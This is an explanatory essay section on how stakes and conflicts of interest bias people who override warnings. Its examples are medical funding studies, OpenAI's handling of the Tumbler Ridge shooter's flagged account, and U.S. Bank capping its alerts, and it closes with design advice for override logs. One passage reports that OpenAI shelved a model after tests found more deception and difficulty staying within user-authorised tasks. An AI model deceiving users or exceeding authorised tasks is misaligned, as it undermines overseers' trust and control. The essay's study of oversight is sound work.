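*Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) describes a case in which the interpretation of a trial's results mattered a great deal. The drug company Merck sponsored the trial, called VIGOR, which compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcers but five times the risk of a heart attack (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The article reporting the trial, published in 2000, said the results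 were consistent with the theory that naproxen protects the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. Of the article's 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked for it. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial showed an increased cardiovascular risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

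This is about the closest parallel in the medical literature to a reviewer overruling an AI system's safety warning. The results contained a warning, and people with a stake in the drug offered an innocent explanation for it. But this is a single, notorious case, and nobody knows what 13 authors without ties to Merck would have written about the same results.

### Reading the same evidence differently

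Review articles are a better comparison for overrides than trials, because someone writing a review, like a manager reading a hazard report, judges evidence that other people have produced. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking is not harmful.

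Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Only the authors' affiliation was associated with the conclusion. The odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high for authors with industry links, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477. This does not mean they were 88 times as likely to find it harmless, because odds exaggerate large differences. Even odds 16 times as high would be a very large effect, and better-quality reviews were no less prone to it. But the tobacco industry could choose whom to support, and may have looked for people who already agreed with it.

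Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019) looked for the same pattern in systematic reviews of drugs and devices. It drew on ten studies covering 1,010 reviews. Reviews with a financial conflict had favourable conclusions about twice as often as the others (risk ratio 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11), but their numerical results were not more favourable (risk ratio 0.84, interval 0.62 to 1.14).

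The figure for results comes from a single study of 124 reviews, and the figure for conclusions from seven studies covering 411. Because these are different sets of reviews, comparing the figures does not establish that the bias enters almost entirely at interpretation. Cochrane leaves open whether the favourable conclusions reflect over-interpretation or real differences in results. Eight of the ten studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because conflicted and independent reviews may differ in other ways. However, two studies that matched similar reviews found much the same for conclusions. Conflicted reviews also tended to score lower on quality of method, so a checklist can detect some of the problems in reviews, even if it misses them in trials.

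People with ties to industry lean the same way when they give advice. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a *British Medical Journal* review of 21 studies, also covered advisory committees, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Financial conflicts were associated with favourable recommendations (risk ratio 1.26, interval 1.09 to 1.44), though here too differences between the groups could explain part of this.

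### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Later work has raised doubts about whether commercial funding alone biases results. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. They measured the size of treatment effects, whereas the Cochrane figures count how often findings were favourable. A ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they found no clear effect.

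Nejstgaard and colleagues found different results when they separated the studies by what each was designed to examine. The ratio was 1.06 in studies based only on who funded the trial, but 0.88 (interval 0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12 per cent, in studies based on whether the funder was likely to have influenced it. They had planned this comparison in advance, which makes a fluke less likely, but they say the result needs confirmation.

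Money and control usually go together. Sismondo writes that "funding is rarely just funding", because companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials that companies pay for. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares degrees of industry involvement in 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. The difference fits the idea that control affects results, but trials become highly cited partly because they succeed, so both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

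*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) examined 63 animal studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the build-up of plaque in arteries. Industry-sponsored studies found a much smaller benefit than the others, 0.73 standard deviations against 1.99. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry money. The difference in conclusions narrowly missed statistical significance, and only three of the 19 had industry as their sole sponsor.

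Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company may gain from caution at this stage, because an overrated drug will later fail in an expensive human trial. University researchers have a different stake, since striking results are easier to publish. Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015), in *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing, mainly from research without industry funding. A statistical correction for the missing studies cut the apparent benefit in the studies without industry funding from 1.99 to 1.25, while the industry figure fell only from 0.73 to 0.58. Publication bias may therefore explain part of the gap. In a second set of 45 studies, on statins and bone, they found no significant difference by sponsor, though industry had funded only six. Macleod (2014), in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*,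 reports that when scientists at the drug company Bayer tried to replicate 65 published findings in-house, they found inconsistencies in 43.

In *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship*, Abdel‐Sattar, Krauth and colleagues (2015) found that animal studies of thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs, reported a larger fall in blood sugar when funded by industry alone than when industry provided no funding, but also far more weight gain, a known side effect. A sponsor that wanted only favorable results would not produce both findings. The companies may have tested higher doses for longer. The comparisons used six studies for blood sugar and four for weight gain, and both differences disappeared when the researchers added studies that industry had partly funded.

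A sponsor's name is therefore a poor guide to the direction of a bias. The direction depends more on what the people involved stand to gain at that stage of the work, and those without commercial funding may have something to gain too. However, this explanation of the animal studies is only a suggestion, made after the researchers had seen the results. Bero took part in most of the studies that found a funding bias and in all three that complicate it, which is some reassurance that this literature wasn't produced only by people looking for one answer.

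### Whether funding is itself a risk of bias

If sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor and checklists do not show why, one remedy is to add funding to the checklist, as Bero proposed to Cochrane in 2013. Bero argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that studies had measured its effect, and that it acts through too many mechanisms for a checklist to catch one by one, including weak comparators, biased coding of outcomes, selective analysis and unpublished trials. Leaving funding out means assuming that researchers can identify and measure all of these directly.

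Sterne replied that the proposal wrongly places the blame on individual trials. Skilled professionals run most industry trials according to detailed written procedures, and there is little evidence that their methods are worse or that fraud is more common. If a company publishes its favorable trials and hides the unfavorable ones, each published trial may be accurate, but a meta-analysis that leaves out the hidden trials will be biased. Marking down the published trials therefore makes little sense. Sterne wanted Cochrane reviews to report conflicts of interest routinely, and to treat them as a reason to search harder for unreported results and look closely at the choice of comparator.

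Sterne's argument is logically stronger, but Bero's is the stronger practical warning, because reviewers who can't find the missing trials still need some way to allow for them. Without an agreed rule, reviewers handled funding differently. Lundh and Hróbjartsson report that about 30 of 100 Cochrane reviews included funding in the bias assessment, although Cochrane's 2011 handbook told reviewers to record it elsewhere. They compare two reviews to show how much this can matter. One found that industry funding made no substantial difference and graded much of its evidence as moderate. The other rated every industry-funded trial as having a high risk of bias and graded its evidence as very low.

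Cochrane settled the dispute by deciding to assess conflicts of interest with a separate tool. Its methods group made that decision in autumn 2015, while revising the risk-of-bias checklist, according to Lundh (2018), *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews*. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a series of questions that help the user decide whether there is "notable concern" about the funders, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole, and whether there was enough information to tell. Reviewers can then check whether their findings change when they leave out the trials that raise concern. The working group held its final consensus meeting in May 2025. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page invites reviewers to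 use an unpublished version, and gave early 2026 as the date for submitting a paper on it.

Sterne's view thus prevailed on the bias checklist, which has no item for funding, but a separate procedure now addresses Bero's concern. The distinction between concern and bias is also useful for overrides. When a manager with a launch date to meet clears a warning, the clearance may still be correct, but the manager's stake is a reason for someone else to check it and to examine the company's safety record with such clearances excluded.

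### Industry money in AI research

Studies of AI research have so far shown more about who funds it than about how funding affects the findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimates that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. But the study measures citations, which do not show whether a paper's findings suited its funder. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies also control the data outsiders would need to study their products. In some areas, there may be few independent studies to compare with the sponsored ones.

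The closest thing to a funding effect is in benchmark scores, the test results that developers publish to show what their models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside evaluators often obtained substantially lower scores than developers reported, and notes that developers frequently use non-standard prompts. The gap does not necessarily mean that anyone distorted the results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, notes that when developers test their own tool, the users are experts, and that errors return when ordinary clinicians use it.

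OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about firms that sell training data to developers and also rank their models, because these firms gain from tests that suit their clients. These cases show motive and opportunity to influence scores, but not how much any score changed.

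The medical review *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, which covers tools that flag broken bones on medical images, compared studies by funding. In four industry-funded studies, the tools caught 94 per cent of fractures and correctly cleared 86 per cent of healthy cases. In 11 studies without such funding, the figures were 89 and 90 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures, and a lower threshold for flagging would be expected to catch more fractures and raise more false alarms, so the comparison shows no clear sponsor effect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every benchmark score as reported by the developer or by someone else, which may make more such comparisons possible if developers and evaluators adopt it.

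### From a whole study to a single flag

Nearly all of this evidence is observational. A company has more reason to pay for a large trial when early results look promising, so its trials might succeed more often even without bias. Sismondo argues that industry funding must be the cause, because other funding has no reason to skew results consistently in one direction. That argument doesn't rule out a difference in the products tested, and the animal studies suggest that academic research can also have a consistent skew. Similarly, if an appliance company finds that its product managers dismiss more of an AI system's warnings than its engineers do, the reason may be that the managers are getting the weaker warnings.

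A risk ratio of 1.27 describes how often whole studies favour a product, and it cannot be converted into a number of wrongly cleared products. A trial involves many people and many choices over several years, so small biases at each step could add up. A manager may clear a flag alone in ten minutes, which leaves less room for bias to accumulate, but no journal, regulator or rival is likely to examine the decision. Whether a stake in the outcome has a larger or smaller effect on a single override than on a study is conjecture.

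The finding about interpretation applies better to AI safety warnings. A reviewer who clears a flag is interpreting an existing finding, as the passive-smoking reviewers did, and wanting a particular answer can affect how people weigh evidence whether they are reading 50 papers or one complaint. Checklists probably have the same weakness here, since a manager could truthfully tick every box on a form and still have chosen a flattering comparison.

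The distinction between money and control is also relevant, though this is less certain. If bias depends on whether the funder can shape the work, a product manager is at greater risk of bias than a university scientist with a company grant, because the manager's employer sets the deadline, decides what information the manager sees and judges their performance.

No study in this literature examined a person overruling an AI system. The manager's interest in the AI cases is also the opposite of a developer's, because the manager gains when the system's warning looks mistaken and the developer gains when its model looks capable. A direct test would apply the meta-researchers' method to overrides. It would group decisions on similar flags by whether the reviewer stood to gain from clearing them, then compare how often reviewers in each group cleared the flags.

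## How a warning is weakened inside an organisation

Comparing how often different reviewers clear similar flags works only if somebody records each clearance. But an organisation can weaken a warning without anyone overriding it on record, either by changing how it handles flags in general or by leaving a flag in place and doing little about it. The table shows how this might happen at the appliance maker.

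| Route | Example | What a log of overrides shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing the flag | The product manager changes "hazard" to "no hazard" | A downward override |
| Raising the bar for action | The company now halts sales only after three reports of the same fault | Nothing |
| Limiting the number of flags | The company sets the AI system to issue at most 20 flags a month | Nothing |
| Moving the decision | The sales director, instead of the safety engineers, now decides whether a hazard report halts sales | An override only if the sales director changes the label |
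| Choosing a milder response | The company adds a warning to the manual and keeps selling the kettle | A flag that the company upheld |

Any of these changes can be legitimate. A company that halts sales over every loose handle should raise its threshold for a halt. But whoever raises it is deciding about all future flags at once, without having to look at the evidence behind any one of them, such as a burnt kettle, and can present the change as ordinary policy.

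A cap on flags can raise the threshold for a warning as the workload grows. Suppose 20 reports a month each carry more than a 4.8 per cent chance of danger, the threshold in the earlier example, and the company caps the system at 20 flags a month. The cap does no harm as long as the system picks the right reports. If sales double and 40 reports pass the threshold, the system still issues only 20 flags, and the other 20 reports never reach a safety engineer even though nobody has judged them safe.

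If a sales director who gains from a launch takes over the decision from an engineer who doesn't, a log of the director's decisions won't show what the engineer would have done. A response milder than the warning called for is even harder to detect, because the company did act. For example, if the company adds a line to the manual instead of halting sales, and that line prevents a tenth of the fires a halt would have prevented, the other nine-tenths still happen.

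### The ChatGPT account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier, an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had flagged her account. OpenAI has confirmed part of what happened next, journalists have reported more, and some of the most serious claims come only from people suing the company.

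OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

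O'Leary does not mention any disagreement among the staff, but the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) had already reported one, citing people familiar with the matter. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, summarises the same report as if the dozen employees had made the decision themselves, which leaves out that the leaders overruled some of them.

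The ban was milder than a referral. It enforced OpenAI's terms of use but did not warn anyone outside the company. It also did not keep the user off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

A log of overrides might show nothing unusual in this case, because the system flagged an account, reviewers agreed that it broke the rules, and the company acted. If the Journal's report is right, the warning OpenAI's leaders rejected came from their own employees, who had looked at what the software found and recommended going further. The case is therefore an imperfect example of people overruling an AI system, but it better illustrates how leaders can greatly weaken a flag even after reviewers confirm it.

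### How OpenAI's bar for telling the police moved

O'Leary also told the minister that OpenAI had changed its criteria for referrals "several months ago", with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria allow for users who may be about to commit violence but never discuss a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

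The published wording of the test has hardly changed. In February, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral had required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI posted in April, still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But OpenAI now accepts less evidence as meeting the test. A company could just as quietly require more evidence under the same wording.

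The date of the change also matters. "Several months" before late February suggests that OpenAI began loosening its criteria before the attack, when it could still have rechecked accounts it had banned without a referral. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. It is unclear whether the earliest version of the new criteria would have covered this account, since O'Leary also credits the company's "continued learnings". Solomon later said that OpenAI would recheck old flags under the new standards and pass on any that met them. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

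In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in the town's newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The apology does not settle whether the company followed its own rules in June 2025, or why it had set them as it did.

### What the lawsuits allege and OpenAI denies

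Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. One complaint alleges that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that management refused a safety team's urging to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). This is close to what the Journal had reported.

On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the attack filed 30 more complaints and newly alleged that the global affairs team had overruled the investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). That team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, and is led by Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges that Lehane or somebody in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It does so "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs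 believe this but do not claim to know it at first hand. Claims Journal reports that the suits also allege that the company put its brand ahead of the risk of deaths.

If that is true, OpenAI moved the decision from its threat assessors to people whose job was to protect the company's image. OpenAI denies it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon also called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors played a role, or that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who said they work with outside experts and try to apply the company's standards to very difficult cases.

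The public evidence so far does not settle who is right. Kwon's account is specific, and Kwon is in a position to know, but is also an executive of the company being sued. Even by that account, the investigators report to a senior executive with responsibilities beyond safety. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are the ones who make money from them. Outside auditors might address that complaint.

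British Columbia filed its own suit later in September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province also accuses OpenAI's leaders of refusing their reviewers' advice, and that no court had tested any of the allegations. By November there were 41 suits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

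OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some of its users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the suits could end without a finding on who made the decision in June 2025.

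In the latest ruling, on 3 December, the judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, but an account of OpenAI's internal debate would have to come from the company's own records and witnesses.

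### The privacy case for a high bar

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues more broadly against lowering the standard for reporting. If it is too low, people could face police investigations, or worse, over private writing. A duty to report would presumably also extend to companies that handle e-mails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but only with hindsight, and would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

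In the threshold model, this argument is that the harm of a false alarm, *c*, is large and falls mostly on users. That harm still has to be weighed against the harm of a miss. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, the threshold for a referral is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. In cases that only just met that threshold, a company would send the police to about 1,000 harmless people for each person planning an attack. Many people would find that intolerable, while others would accept it to prevent a school shooting. A demand for "credible and imminent" danger implies a much higher threshold.

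The model also assumes that upholding a flag prevents the harm, but a call to the police might not have prevented the shooting. The Journal reports that local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. British Columbia says in its suit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is possible but very hard to prove.

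The decision not to call the police doesn't reveal the company's motive. A company that cared only about its users' privacy and one that cared only about avoiding bad publicity could both have set a high threshold for calling the police and applied it to this account. Geist proposes making companies publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. Published standards would at least show when a company had changed them.

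### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

A 2018 case against U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, provides much firmer evidence of a motive. American law requires banks to report transactions they suspect involve crime. Monitoring software raises alerts, investigators review them, and a bank files a suspicious activity report if it finds no reasonable explanation for the transaction. U.S. Bank's stake was the cost of employing investigators.

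The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, set out the facts in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank's monitoring software, Searchspace, ran 22 queries, or rules, against its transactions. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month, and it capped the alerts from the six queries that generated the most. It had only 30 investigators as late as 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts reviewed depended increasingly on "staffing levels", and called this "a risk item".

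The bank knew that its caps on alerts were excluding suspicious transactions because its own staff had tested for this. From 2007, investigators ran "below-threshold" tests, reviewing a sample of the alerts that fell just outside the limits. If the limits were sensible, few of these should have been worth reporting. In November 2011, the staff found that an average of 50 per cent of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that the figure was regularly above 25 per cent and went as high as 80.

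In the threshold model, ignoring cases with a 50 per cent chance of being reportable makes sense only if a wasted investigation is at least as bad as a missed report. The bank might have believed this if it considered only its own payroll costs, but the law did not allow it to accept missed reports in exchange for lower payroll costs.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more alerts. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem, and that it kept the caps so it could employ fewer people. Without the tests, the bank had no regular measure of what it was missing. Nobody could have found the problem in a log of investigators' decisions, because the investigators had never received the missing alerts.

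In addition to the caps, the software issued no new alert on an account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth pursuing. Another review, of wire transfers in June 2013, found that the software had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100.

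The bank treated warnings from its own staff similarly. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work wrote to the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". A successor who raised concerns by e-mail in 2012 was reprimanded for putting them in writing. In 2013, employees listed the alert caps among the bank's vulnerabilities in a presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. Officials also hid the caps from the bank's main regulator. The regulator had asked for an independent check of Searchspace, but the employee who managed the software wrote the checks himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "until we are forced to go there", the colleague's signature would do.

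The bank later re-examined sample periods, mostly of six months, for each of its failures. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million in transactions. Suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the reports. There was about one report for every 11 alerts, so most of the new alerts were probably false alarms, and reviewing them all would have taken a lot of work. The bank's mistake was to limit its search for suspicious activity to what its staff could handle, instead of basing its staffing on the risk.

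Like OpenAI, U.S. Bank chose a milder response in one case. Scott Tucker, a longtime customer, was running an illegal payday-lending business through accounts in the names of companies nominally owned by Native American tribes. In 2011, one of the bank's investigators told supervisors that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no report. It left Tucker's other accounts open and opened new ones, and more than $176 million from the business flowed through them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The bank reported Tucker only after prosecutors subpoenaed it in November 2013. Unlike OpenAI, which disputes that it had any duty to warn the police, the bank had a clear legal duty to report.

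U.S. Bancorp (2018), the bank's parent company, put the total penalties at $613 million. It also admitted wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. FinCEN credited the bank with cooperating and investing heavily in better staff and technology. The case is extreme, and the queries were fixed rules, much simpler than a modern AI system. But any organisation that can adjust how many warnings its software issues could cap them in the same way, and a more accurate system would not help if the organisation did so.

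### When a company upholds a costly warning

Companies do sometimes act on safety warnings when doing so is against their immediate interests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

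The AI system drew attention to the reports, but the engineers produced the decisive evidence, and managers chose the standard that the kettle had to meet. If the engineers had found nothing, the same managers might have cleared the system's flags. The postponement therefore would not show that the company defers to the system.

The company may also have a commercial reason for caution, because a kettle that caught fire could bring lawsuits and damage its reputation. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how typical the decision was. A company that postpones an announced launch has to give some explanation, but one that raises its threshold for acting on a warning and launches on time may never have to mention the warning.

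## What an override log must record, and what happens when it is used for training

Banks have tracked overrides for decades. A credit-scoring model gives each loan applicant a score, and the bank normally refuses applicants who score below a set cut-off. Staff may still approve them, and have a stake in doing so if the bank rewards them for new business. American regulators call such an approval a low-side override, which is a downward override. Refusing an applicant who scored above the cut-off is a high-side override, which is an upward one.

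### How banks count overrides

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, explained how to measure both kinds of override in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off who were approved, and the high-side rate is the share of applicants above it who were refused.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and 8,000 of them score above the cut-off for approval. The bank's staff refuse 400 of those 8,000 and approve 200 of the other 2,000. They have overruled twice as many approvals as refusals, but they overruled 5 per cent of the approvals indicated by the score (the high-side rate) and 10 per cent of the refusals (the low-side rate). An appliance maker that logged only the flags its managers cleared could not work out the equivalent rates.

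The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override relies on a fact the model did not have, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to report overrides by reason and track how the loans performed, so that they could see whether gut feeling was losing them money.

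The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, uses nearly the same categories in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007. According to the manual, banks often keep the code marking a loan as an exception after the original reason for it no longer applies, so that they can compare exceptions with ordinary loans. Examiners check whether a bank drops or changes these codes in ways that spoil the comparison. The appliance maker would have the same problem if someone deleted the record of a cleared flag after engineers had fixed the fault.

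The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates, and the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the same manual, warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. But the manual also lists very few or no exceptions as a warning sign, because the bank's policy may be too vague for anyone to break.

Some banks made their override rates look lower by using a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. In the OCC's example, applicants who scored between 190 and 210 went to an analyst, and the bank left them out of its override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended counting from 210, so that approving somebody with a score of 200 would be a low-side override. A reviewer's stake probably does the most harm in doubtful cases, so leaving them out hides the decisions that most need checking. The appliance maker could do the same by adding a "possible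 hazard" label and counting only the "hazard" flags that managers cleared.

The OCC also recommended a chronology log, a dated record of events and changes in strategy that might affect the results, and noted that many banks did not keep one. The FDIC manual explains that small changes belong in the log because a bank that sends more of its card offers to people with low scores takes on more risk without changing its minimum score.

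### The banking rules now in force

The United States has since withdrawn much of this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin on 17 April 2026, along with general guidance on model risk from 2011. Three regulators jointly issued the replacement, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It does not mention overrides, but it recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and mentions conflicts of interest between the staff who build models and those who check them.

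The new guidance does not cover generative AI, AI agents, or simple rule-based software, and this last category may include monitoring rules like the ones U.S. Bank capped. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) does not withdraw the agency's credit card manual, so the manual's advice on overrides appears to stand.

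Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets binding rules for banks that use their own models to rate borrowers and so to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank usually needs less capital for a safer borrower, which gives it a stake in overrides that make borrowers look safer. It must document when staff may override a rating, record each override and who was responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform. The analysis must also cover each responsible person separately, which could reveal a manager whose overrides turn out badly even when the bank's average looks fine.

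The European Banking Authority gives more detail in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures*, which cover the probability of default (PD) and the resulting loss (LGD). Staff may make a rating more cautious by any amount, but the bank must limit how much less cautious they can make it. For each override, the bank should record its size, reason and date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff should choose the reason from a set list. The bank should also set a maximum override rate for each model and check whether overrides improve or worsen its predictions.

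The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, ECB (2026), defines an override to include any final rating that differs from the one the model's fixed method would give. Where a rating depends mainly on human judgment, the guide also expects different analysts to re-rate a sample of borrowers independently. These are the most complete rules on overrides in banking, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) does not tell banks to record what the person making the override stood to gain.

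### A record for each finding

The appliance maker could adapt the banks' method to its hazard reports. It should open a record for every finding the AI system makes, whether or not anyone overrides it, and include the reports the system passes. Otherwise it won't be able to count upward overrides or calculate override rates.

| Field | Example | What the company cannot test without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
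| Original finding and score | "Hazard", 0.71 | Whether reviewers treat equally strong flags alike |
| System version | Version 3.2, installed on 4 May | Whether overrides rose because the system changed |
| Reviewer and approver | Kettle product manager; no approver | Whether one person's clearances turn out worse than other people's |
| Stake | Launch in 12 days, with a bonus for meeting the date | Whether people clear more flags when they gain by it |
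| Reason | Fault confined to prototype batch 7 | Which kinds of reason prove reliable |
| Evidence consulted | Opened the complaint but not the photograph | Whether reviewers look harder for faults in unwelcome findings |
| Time taken | 50 seconds | Whether reviewers rush some decisions and labour over others |
| Other people consulted | None | Whether reviewers avoid or ignore colleagues who might disagree |
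| Later outcome | No fire or return within 24 months | Whether the clearance was correct |
| Changes of threshold | Score needed for a flag raised from 0.5 to 0.6 on 1 June | Whether flags fell because the products became safer |
| Flags withdrawn before review | Report reworded and run again | Whether warnings disappear before anyone has to override them |

The log must preserve the system's original finding. If a manager's "no hazard" replaces the system's "hazard" in the database, anyone who checks a year later will think the system found no hazard. The log must also record the system's score, because a fair comparison needs similar cases. When OCC examiners looked for discrimination in lending, they could compare applicants whom staff had approved by override with refused applicants who had similar scores.

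The company should record the manager's stake itself, taking launch dates, bonus terms and reporting lines directly from its own systems. This is more reliable than asking the manager to declare the stake, and it avoids the kind of declaration that made advisers in the coin-jar experiments exaggerate more. Recording the dates also lets the company compare a manager's decisions two weeks before a launch with those made six months earlier.

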